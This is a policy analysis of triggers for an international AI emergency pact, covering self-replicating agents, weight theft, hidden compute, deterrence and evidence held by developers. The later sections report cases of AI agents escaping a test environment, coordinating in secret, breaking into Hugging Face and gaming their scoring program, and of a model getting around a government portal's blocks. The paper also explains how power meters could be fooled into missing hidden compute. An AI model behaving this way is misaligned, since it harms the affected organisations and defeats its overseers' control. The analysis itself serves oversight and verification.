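It is hard to prove that nobody approved a copy, so the clause should set a deadline for showing that someone did. Anyone who claims that the copy was authorised would have, say, 12 hours from the certifier's request to produce a record of the approval made before the copy started. If no record arrived, the certifier would treat the copy as unauthorised.

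To prove a copy's identity, the certifier could compare its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weight files, with the original's. Identical files have identical fingerprints, and developers could deposit their models' fingerprints in advance without handing over the weights. But compressing a model changes its fingerprint, and Pan and colleagues used compressed models in their first runs. For a compressed or altered copy, the certifier would have to compare the weights themselves, which requires access to the original weights.

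The fourth condition has two parts because an AI could copy itself many times in 24 hours. In Palisade's experiment, a new copy appeared about every 54 minutes. If every copy kept making another at that rate, one would become 64 in under five and a half hours. Real growth would probably be much slower, since few machines are both that poorly defended and equipped with a suitable chip, but the parties to a pact could still miss their best chance to stop it if they waited a full day.

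### Three difficult cases

*A person starts the copy.* If an employee takes a model's weights and starts the model on a rented server, the clause isn't met, because a person chose the computer. That event is theft and needs its own trigger. The case is harder to classify if a criminal tells an agent to spread and then walks away, but under the clause's last sentence, machines the agent finds for itself still count. The certifier therefore doesn't have to work out what the criminal wanted, and nobody can defeat the trigger by producing an old instruction.

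A company that would gain from the response could set off this trigger by secretly releasing a self-replicating agent. The mandated response should therefore be limited to finding and stopping the copies.

If the model is open-weight, thousands of people may be running it legally, so matching weights prove almost nothing about how a copy got there. The certifier also cannot require that the system moved its own weights, because in some of Palisade's runs the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face instead. The certifier would need records showing that one running system had started another, but an agent with full control of a machine could alter the records kept on it. Records from the cloud provider or network operator would be more reliable, so the pact would have to require those companies to keep them. Even after a conclusive finding, the developer could not recall the model, so the response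 would have to fall mainly on whoever runs the affected machines.

*An agent launches sub-agents on its owner's account.* This is ordinary behaviour, and most of it should not count. If the agent uses a model hosted on its developer's servers, the sub-agents send more requests to those servers but create no new set of weights, so the second condition is not met. This condition would also exclude an agent program that spread to hacked machines while still relying on the developer's servers. That gap is tolerable as long as the developer notices, because the developer can cut off every copy at once.

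With an open-weight model, however, each helper could be a full copy. Suppose the owner has approved ten copies and the agent launches forty overnight on machines rented from several companies. Thirty copies are unauthorised, and the draft would trigger an international emergency over what may be a badly configured budget. The clause needs an exception for copies that the account's owner stops within an hour of learning about them. A copy that kept running after the owner tried to stop it would still count.

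## Confirmed theft of model weights as a trigger

Theft here means that a person, rather than the AI system itself, copies a model's weights without permission. It is an attractive trigger because nobody can undo it. Even if the developer switches off its own service, it can't recall a copy from someone else's computers. RAND, an American research institute, points out that the thief can then exploit the developer's investment in data, research and compute.

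Stolen weights come without some of the original safeguards. Developers screen users' requests with programs that run on their own servers, and a thief can run the model without those programs. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can usually undo this with further training. The limits OpenAI placed on GPT-6 Astra's hacking capabilities would therefore do little to stop someone who had the model's weights.

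The harm from stolen weights may come much later and in another country. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study of weight security, named the development of biological weapons as a possible misuse. A trigger that fires at the theft gives the parties time to prepare.

### What counts as theft

| Event | What outsiders get | Owner's permission | Example |
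|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The weights | No | An intruder copies a model from a developer's servers |
| Leak | The weights | Only for the first recipients | Someone posts Meta's LLaMA online after Meta shares it with researchers (2023) |
| Access without copying | Use or sight of the model | No | A stranger uses a private model with an exposed key |
| Open release | The weights | Yes | Alibaba publishes a Qwen model |
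| Distillation | The model's answers | Disputed | A company trains its own model on a competitor's answers |

A leaked API key can give outsiders access to private models without exposing their weights. An xAI employee published one by mistake, and for two months anyone who found it could have queried at least 60 private models, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025).

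Intruders who reach the weight files are harder to classify, because they could have copied whatever they could read. Researchers from the security firm Wiz broke into three AI platforms and reached customers' private models, as TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reported. The researchers told the companies about the flaws. Under a pact that treated all unauthorised access as theft, useful research like this could trigger an emergency.

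In autumn 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. On 6 October it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). A second break-in followed on 24 October. Fireworks initially thought this one had exposed only synthetic test data, but on 6 November it warned that real customer records might be involved (UA.News, *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*). By 10 November it had also confirmed unauthorised access to some customers' incomplete model weights.

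Confirming that an intruder accessed the weights does not prove that they copied them, and "incomplete" could mean either an unfinished model or part of a finished one. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which draws on Bloomberg, describes "partially created" models. An unfinished model may run but perform badly, while part of a finished model may not run at all. A pact could require that the thief obtained enough of the weights to run the model. It could also presume that an intruder who reached the complete files had copied them, unless the developer's records ruled that out.

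### Distillation and the dispute with Beijing

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic calls this a "legitimate training method". But in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress.

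On 23 April, the White House also accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*).

On 8 September three US security agencies published a more detailed advisory, which named six Chinese companies and said they had made millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. The next day Beijing told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

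The US and Chinese governments disagree about what counts as theft as well as about the facts. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property, while the Chinese embassy called American talk of "so-called 'distillation'" a deliberate attack on China's AI industry (CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*). Computer Weekly noted that American developers also face accusations of training on other people's data without permission, which Beijing can easily cite in reply.

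Just Security, a website on law and national security, distinguishes adversarial distillation by its methods, such as fraudulent accounts and deliberate evasion of defences. The distinction is reasonable, but the accusers hold nearly all the evidence. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could reach. The suspicious part is the coordination between accounts, which outsiders can't see without Anthropic's records. The advisory's warning signs, such as accounts in use around the clock, also come from the provider's data.

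A trigger for weight theft should therefore explicitly exclude distillation. A model trained on another model's answers has its own weights, so the two events are distinct in principle. Beijing would probably insist on this exclusion, but it would be a concession for Washington. The advisory called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. If that is right, a pact limited to weights would not address America's main complaint.

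### What could confirm a theft

*Outbound traffic.* A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Sending it out at 1 gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. At 10 megabits per second it takes more than 18 days, but the transfer is easier to miss among a company's normal traffic. Network records show how much data left and where it went, but not what it was if the thief encrypted it. An employee who carries the weights out on a drive creates no outbound traffic. A rival state could check these records only if the developer or its network operator handed them over, and it would have to trust that they were complete.

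A rival state could check a recovered copy of the weights against the digital fingerprint that the developer deposited earlier, if the thief has not altered the files. A match proves that the copy is genuine but not where it came from, because the victim could put its own copy of the weights on a drive and claim to have found the drive in a rival's laboratory. Neutral inspectors would therefore have to recover the copy themselves, preferably with both sides present.

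A thief who wants a ransom may prove the theft by publishing a small piece of the weights. A fingerprint of the whole file cannot verify a single piece, so developers should deposit fingerprints of many small blocks. Anyone could then verify the published piece without seeing the rest.

*Model fingerprinting.* Other fingerprints are meant to survive compression and further training. In one approach, the owner trains the model on selected texts and later tests whether a suspect model has memorised them. *KinGuard* (2026) gives the suspect model the opening of a planted text and compares the model's continuation with the original. *EverTracer* (2025) makes five altered versions of each text by replacing 30 per cent of the words or word fragments, then compares the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to the original and to the altered versions. A model that had memorised the original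 should assign it an unusually high probability by comparison.

KinGuard reports success rates of 69, 98 and 100 per cent for a fingerprinted Llama 2 model after further training on each of three datasets, so a thief's choice of training data could considerably affect the result. The EverTracer tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models that would matter most in a pact.

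The other approach examines the weights directly. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, calculate a fingerprint from the singular values and eigenvalues of some of a model's weight matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and they stay the same under some changes that a thief could use as a disguise. For example, these two matrices have their entries in different places, but the singular values of both are 3 and 1:

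| Original | | After swapping the rows | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that their method also withstood compression and further training, with fewer false positives than earlier methods. It can help distinguish theft from distillation, because a distilled model might pick up some of the original's planted behaviour but would not have the original's weights. However, the certifier needs the suspect model's weights, whereas some planted fingerprints can be checked using only the model's answers.

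KinGuard's success rates measure how often the method recognises a fingerprinted model, not how often it would wrongly match an unrelated one. Suppose a certifier runs ten independent checks. A stolen model has a 69 per cent chance of passing each check (KinGuard's lowest figure), and an unrelated model has a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure). If five or more passes count as a match, the certifier catches about 94 per cent of stolen models and wrongly matches 0.16 per cent of unrelated ones. Screening 1,000 unrelated models would still produce one or two false accusations. The real figures could be much worse, since a stolen model that fails one check may well fail the others.

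An accuser could also invent a fingerprint after the fact by choosing questions it already knows the suspect model will answer in a particular way. Zhang and colleagues list such false claims among the weaknesses of existing methods. The parties could prevent this by requiring developers to deposit the test, the pass mark and the expected answers before any dispute.

*Secret intelligence.* The most capable thieves are the least likely to let anyone test their copy. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues divide attackers into five classes:

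- amateurs;
- professional hackers looking for easy targets;
- criminal syndicates and insiders;
- leading state cyber agencies on standard operations;
- the most capable of those agencies on their highest-priority operations.

The report also identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's company. The report sets out five security levels, broadly matched to the attackers that each should withstand. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were between the second and third levels. This is one person's guess, since the laboratories don't publish their levels, but it suggests that a determined state could steal the weights.

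A state could run a stolen model in secret, and the best evidence against it might be an intercepted message or an informant's report. A rival couldn't check either without learning how the accuser had obtained it. A pact could allow an inspection based on such intelligence, but certification should require evidence that the certifier can test.

### What the existing rules count

Most of the rules that mention weight theft require some further harm or risk.

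| Rule | What happens to the weights | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Resulting death or bodily injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, original version | Compromise or release | Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |
| New York's RAISE Act, amended version, in force from January 2027 | Unauthorised access, modification or exfiltration | Resulting death or bodily injury |
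| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, voluntary | Exfiltration, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No death or injury |

Property damage counts under California's catastrophic-risk clause but not its weight-theft clause, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The catastrophic-risk clause requires more than $1 billion of damage from a single incident, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The model must also have done something specific, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. If thieves used a stolen model to take $500 million from banks and nobody was hurt, neither clause would apply.

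California's wording avoids one dispute, because it requires unauthorised access but not proof of copying. But someone must still show that the access led to a death or injury, perhaps months later and in another country, which is likely to be harder than proving copying.

New York's original version was closer to an emergency trigger because it did not require harm to have occurred, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explained. The governor signed it in December 2025, and lawmakers then amended it to bring it closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text published by the New York State Senate uses California's weight-theft clause. The original standard of "increased risk" would have been easier to establish soon after a theft than a resulting death, though rivals could still have argued about how much of an increase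 mattered.

The European code comes closest to treating theft as sufficient, although a company could dispute whether a breach was "serious". None of these rules binds a rival government. California also exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law.

### Silence, slow attribution and open models

The risk of lawsuits makes a developer's admission believable, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep quiet, and much of the benefit of a warning goes to others. Some companies still disclose leaks and breaches. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models, but the model was an older one, so admitting the loss did relatively little harm. Fireworks disclosed its breaches while it was reportedly negotiating new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, but its customers had users of their own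 to warn, so it could hardly have kept the breaches secret.

A leading developer whose model was stolen might face no such pressure. As of mid-November 2026, no leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a flagship model's weights. There may have been no such theft, or the victims may have kept quiet or never noticed.

Identifying the thief may take too long to be useful in an emergency. Fireworks had not publicly identified its attackers by early November. In an older case, US prosecutors said Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began copying confidential files about AI chips and software in May 2022, but they did not charge him until March 2024.

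Other developers do not have to wait until then to tighten security. If the victim told the certifier how the intruder got in, the certifier could require every developer to check for the same weakness within a week. But rivals would also learn how to attack any developer that had not fixed the problem, so the certifier might have to share a test for the weakness without the full method of attack.

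Open-weight models weaken the case for the trigger more fundamentally. If an open-weight model matches the stolen one six months after the theft, the theft gives the thief about a six-month advantage. If confirming the theft takes four of those months, the response has only two months to make a difference. Declaring an international emergency would hardly be worthwhile for a model barely ahead of the open ones.

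But thieves could do a lot of damage with six months of exclusive access to an unusually capable hacking model, and the gap may not stay that short. If Chinese open-weight developers depend on distillation as heavily as the US agencies claim, better defences against distillation would leave their models further behind and make stolen weights more valuable. The parties could limit the trigger to models that clearly outperform every open-weight model, but they would then have to agree on the tests. A simpler rule would cover each model for a fixed period, say a year from its first use, and let the parties extend that period for models with capabilities that no open-weight model has matched.

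## Unexplained large-scale compute use as a trigger

A government that has stolen a model, or is building one in secret, needs thousands of chips to develop it much further. Chips use electricity and take up space, so a rival might notice them even if the weights never leak. But "unexplained compute" can describe two different events:

- A data centre does more computing than its owner declared to the other parties. This may point to a hidden project.
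- A company's own staff find computing on its machines that none of them can account for. This may point to an AI system acting without permission.

In both cases, compute is unexplained when metered use differs from declared use. Without declarations, a rival has nothing to compare metered use against and would see only a busy data centre, one of many in the world. A pact must therefore require owners to declare their computing before it can treat any of it as unexplained.

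The size of the gap also depends on how the parties count operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) counts every operation the chips carry out, whereas developers often count only those the training method requires. A developer that saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later could honestly declare 10^25 operations although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

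### How many chips and how much power

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. The table shows how long this site, and one ten times larger, would need to reach three totals.

| Total operations | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
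|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 7.9 years | 290 days |

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 70 megawatts (MW) for the chips alone and about 150 MW with their servers and network equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 MW. The smaller site would therefore need 13 to 15 MW. From outside, it would look like an ordinary large data centre, with a substation and cooling equipment. The same report cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, so the site would hardly stand out.

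Secret projects will also become harder to spot. Each year, chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt as the year before, according to *Mechanisms to Verify*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If both trends continued, a project that needs 15 MW today would need about 3 MW next year and 0.7 MW the year after.

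### Who can see what

Shavit (2023) began this line of research by asking how inspectors could monitor chips to check compliance with rules on large training runs. Outsiders can see some evidence of a large project, but the owner usually holds the more informative evidence.

| Sign | Who can see it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Manufacturers, sellers and customs officials | What the chips are doing, and where smuggled chips went |
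| Satellite and heat images | States and companies with satellites | What is inside the building |
| Electricity use | The grid operator, or an inspector with a meter | What the chips are computing |
| Cloud billing and job logs | The cloud provider | Whether the customer described the job truthfully |
| On-chip records | The owner, and inspectors the owner admits | Whether the owner altered them |

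Satellites are most useful while a site is under construction. Teague and colleagues examined an extreme case, a data centre on the seabed. They think heat sensors would probably miss even a 150 to 200 MW site outside shallow, calm water. But building it would require pressure vessels, which few shipyards make, and one of perhaps 20 to 30 power-cable ships, and rivals can track both. The researchers consider underground or disguised sites on land a likelier way to cheat. Such a site might not show up in grid records either, since the type of reactor used in aircraft carriers could power it.

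Cloud providers already record chip-hours, power and network traffic for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). On-chip records could in principle reveal much more, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that inspectors would need tamper-resistant ways to read them, which do not yet exist.

An electricity meter outside the chips is harder to tamper with, but it measures energy, and the energy per operation varies. An owner can do the declared work in the most economical way, while the inspector has to allow for the least economical way. The energy saved can power hidden work. In simplified form, Kimpson and colleagues' limit is

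hidden operations ≤ [declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per operation) + slack in overheads] / lowest energy per hidden operation.

Suppose, ignoring overheads, that the owner declares 100 operations that could each take between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. If each takes 0.8, the owner uses 80 units, but the inspector must accept a reading of up to 120. The owner could use the other 40 units for 50 hidden operations at 0.8 units each, provided the chips have time to run them.

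Kimpson and colleagues tested Nvidia's A100, an older chip, and calculated that hidden work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times the site's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which chips process faster. Real schedules may never reach this cautious upper limit, but one designed to fool the meter hid work equal to at least 0.41 of declared capacity. At that fraction, the owner of the 10,000-chip site could hide about 10^25 operations in 29 days, as much as a complete training run in the first row of the table. Under the strictest conditions, with the inspector able to rerun the declared work, the figure falls to 0.059, and hiding 10^25 operations would take more than six months.

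The pattern of a chip's current reveals more about its work than its total energy use does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the pattern of the declared work, which was answering requests and sitting idle, and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Earlier detectors had learned from examples of forbidden work, and one caught only 43 per cent of training that used an unfamiliar disguise.

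Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate sensors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is too few to establish a rate. Inspectors could wait until many chips gave the alarm together, since a large training run uses many at once. But the test involved one chip, a tiny model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work in a full data centre.

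The experiment also shows how an honest mistake in a declaration could set off a trigger. When the inspector's reference recordings left out the idle chip, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. Missing hidden training is worse, because no alarm alerts the inspectors. An operator who secretly included 90 seconds of training in the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level could make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training entirely. Inspectors therefore need to control the reference recordings as well as the sensor.

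### Computing that a company's staff cannot explain

The second event can be much smaller. Suppose an AI system obtains 50 chips inside its developer's data centre and runs copies of itself on them for a day. At the same speed and utilisation as before, the copies would use about 1.7 × 10^21 operations, less than a five-thousandth of 10^25. That is below a threshold for hidden training runs, and the electricity use would be too small for satellites or grid operators to detect.

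A better threshold would be that nobody takes responsibility for the compute use. The company would compare its meters with its job records, and the event would count if nobody authorized to start the job confirmed doing so within, say, 12 hours. Most of these cases would probably still have ordinary explanations. An employee may have left without stopping an experiment, an agent may have started the job under its user's account, or hackers may be mining cryptocurrency with stolen credentials.

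The mandated response should therefore be mild at first. The company would isolate the job, save its records and notify the certifier. If the records showed that an AI system had started unauthorised copies of itself on outside machines, the replication trigger could apply instead. The main weakness is that outsiders would have to rely on the company to report the job.

### How long an owner should have to answer

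Gaps between metered and declared use at a data centre can also have innocent causes:

- The owner left out recalculated operations.
- A training run crashed and had to repeat some of its work. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, as Teague and colleagues note.
- A cloud customer ran a climate simulation, which power readings alone cannot distinguish from AI training.
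- Engineers were stress-testing new chips.
- The site was doing secret government work that had nothing to do with AI.

An owner could probably document a crash from its own logs within a day. It might need several days to get a customer's permission to reveal a simulation, and it may be unable to document secret work without exposing it. A very short deadline would cause false alarms in many of these cases.

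But a hidden run continues while everyone waits. If the parties will accept another 10^24 operations before they respond, the owner of a 10,000-chip site can have 2.9 days to answer. The owner of a 100,000-chip site can have only about seven hours, which is too short for an honest owner to collect a customer's records. A pact could let the owner of a large site either answer within seven hours or pause the disputed work and have three days. An owner who denied any extra work would have nothing to pause, so inspectors would come at once.

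These deadlines are only examples, though they are close to the 24 hours in WHO's rules and the 48 hours in the nuclear test ban treaty. Secret government work needs a separate arrangement, such as a fixed computing allowance that each state declares in advance without saying what it is for. The allowance would have to be too small to hide a training run.

### Letting each state judge for itself

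*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system with no agreed certifier. It argues that states will sabotage a rival's attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state should expect to lose its project if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

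A state would start with espionage and could escalate to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then to physical attacks, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear to one another in advance. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers.

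MAIM's one advantage over a pact is that the accused state cannot veto the finding. But each state sets its own threshold and judges its own evidence, so the accused can always say that its rival's judgment was biased.

The main objection, made by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that the things rivals can most easily observe, such as chips and data centres, are a poor guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Scher and colleagues. The 10,000-chip site could perform that many operations in 12 days. Arnold also describes a false-alarm scenario in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips and prepares to attack, when China is only building a national cloud service.

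He adds that progress may come too quickly for spies to follow and that the work may be spread across many laboratories. Spying could itself raise tensions, since a state that watches a rival's project can also steal from it.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, finds a circular argument in the proposal. The threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state needs that access to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests setting the trigger earlier, at something easier to monitor, such as the concentration of chips in data centres, though this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

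Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would reduce the danger, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept them. They offer one specific red line, a large fleet of AI systems developing the next generation of AI without human involvement. They also argue that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid.

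The first part of the reply is largely right, since states would spy on and misjudge each other anyway. The power grid comparison is weaker. If an attack blacked out a country, everyone would know it had happened, and the vagueness would be about how severe an attack had to be to count. With a suspected hidden training run, governments may disagree about whether there was a run at all. A vague line can make a state cautious about approaching it, but it doesn't help other states agree on whether that state has crossed it.

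### Inspection before emergency action

A compute gap is a much better trigger for an inspection than for emergency action. Suppose that one of 500 large data centres contains a hidden, forbidden project, and that metering flags it along with 2 per cent of the others. Inspectors then have about 11 suspect sites. If the owners' answers clear nine of the ten sites without a forbidden project, two suspects remain, including the one with the project. Inspectors would have strong grounds to visit both, but a state that sabotaged both would be attacking an innocent owner.

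The parties also would not have to agree on the likely cause before an inspection. Inspectors could find a hidden project, a careless declaration or a faulty meter. Emergency action would need a further finding, such as a forbidden training run on the site or a refusal to admit any approved inspector.

The accused state should not be able to block the inspection. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspections require consensus approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own site, although both could still gather intelligence by their own means. A pact could avoid this by making the inspection automatic if the owner misses the deadline for supplying the agreed records.

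Inspecting sites quickly enough is a harder problem. The nuclear test ban gives inspectors six days to arrive, and a site with 100,000 chips could complete two runs of 10^25 operations in that time. The parties would need to station inspectors permanently at sites of that size.

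## Evidence held by private AI developers

Inspectors at a data centre can read its power meters, but they need the developer's records to learn what the chips were computing. The logs, weights and internal tests that would prove that a trigger had been met usually belong to the company that the mandated response would hurt, and that company could destroy or withhold them. Outsiders may also lack the evidence for weeks even when nobody tries to hide it, as two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed.

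### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents under test got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet and leave messages for one another | One team at OpenAI |
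| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to a hacking test but let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, and shuts it down | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI system | The public |
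| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a joint one | The public |

OpenAI had warning signs for more than six weeks before the break-in but missed some and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios reports that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped how significant the agents' messages were. A pact that starts a deadline when a company "knows" something should therefore specify whose knowledge counts. For the agents' unauthorised activity, the deadline period would have started by 27 June if an on-call engineer's knowledge is enough, but weeks later if a senior manager has to understand it.

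Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but could not tell which model was behind them. On 17 July OpenAI, worried as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI asked about the credentials in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had taken them, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had collected this evidence separately, so the match was hard to dispute. However, it was discovered when it was because OpenAI searched its files and asked Hugging Face about the credentials.

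The records of the victim, Hugging Face, showed what the agents did but were less useful for explaining why they attacked. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent, and Hugging Face's later forensic report supported this. Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would help them pass the test. But most of the agents' written reasoning was in OpenAI's logs, and the investigators who read those logs came to a different conclusion.

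### The Medicare portal

In June an internal OpenAI model, asked to research public spending on medicines, got around the blocks on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. It reached non-public files, though OpenAI has found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

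| Date | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model reaches the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 89 |
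| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 93 |

Apparently nobody knew for the first 55 days that OpenAI's agent had got into a Medicare portal. OpenAI found the incident only because the Hugging Face break-in led it to review billions of past runs. The Australian government did not know for another 29 days. The company wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), and it has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29-day delay after discovery. To shorten the 55 days before it, a pact would have to make developers search their own logs regularly.

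OpenAI's first account was also wrong on one point. In its email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. A later briefing for the responsible minister also reported no such evidence and called the incident "low impact". But a statement from late September, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Early notices will often contain mistakes like this, so a pact should let developers correct them without penalty. The first notice should lead to the preservation of records rather than to a verdict.

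The Australian government added delays of its own, which a staffed contact point would have reduced. A victim may also want to keep a breach quiet. The agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed.

### METR's investigation from inside OpenAI

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July and admitted the researchers for six days over three visits. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents had concealed their actions. OpenAI chose the period the questions would cover, 26 June to 13 July.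 METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The researchers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. The agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so they could trick the scoring program, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

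There was a lot that the researchers could not check:

- They could not run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for datasets.
- They could not examine the warning signs from May, or the agents' takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- They had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem.

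The researchers also had to establish whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by keyword. After they pointed out this limitation, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the message activity.

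Checking a random sample of 100 messages for matching transcripts is a good way to detect large gaps but not small ones. If 5 per cent of the messages had no matching transcript, the sample would miss the gap only 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent, of the time. If a company removed the transcript behind one crucial message out of 63,000, the sample would include that message only about 0.16 per cent of the time. If the company also removed the message, there would be no mismatch to find.

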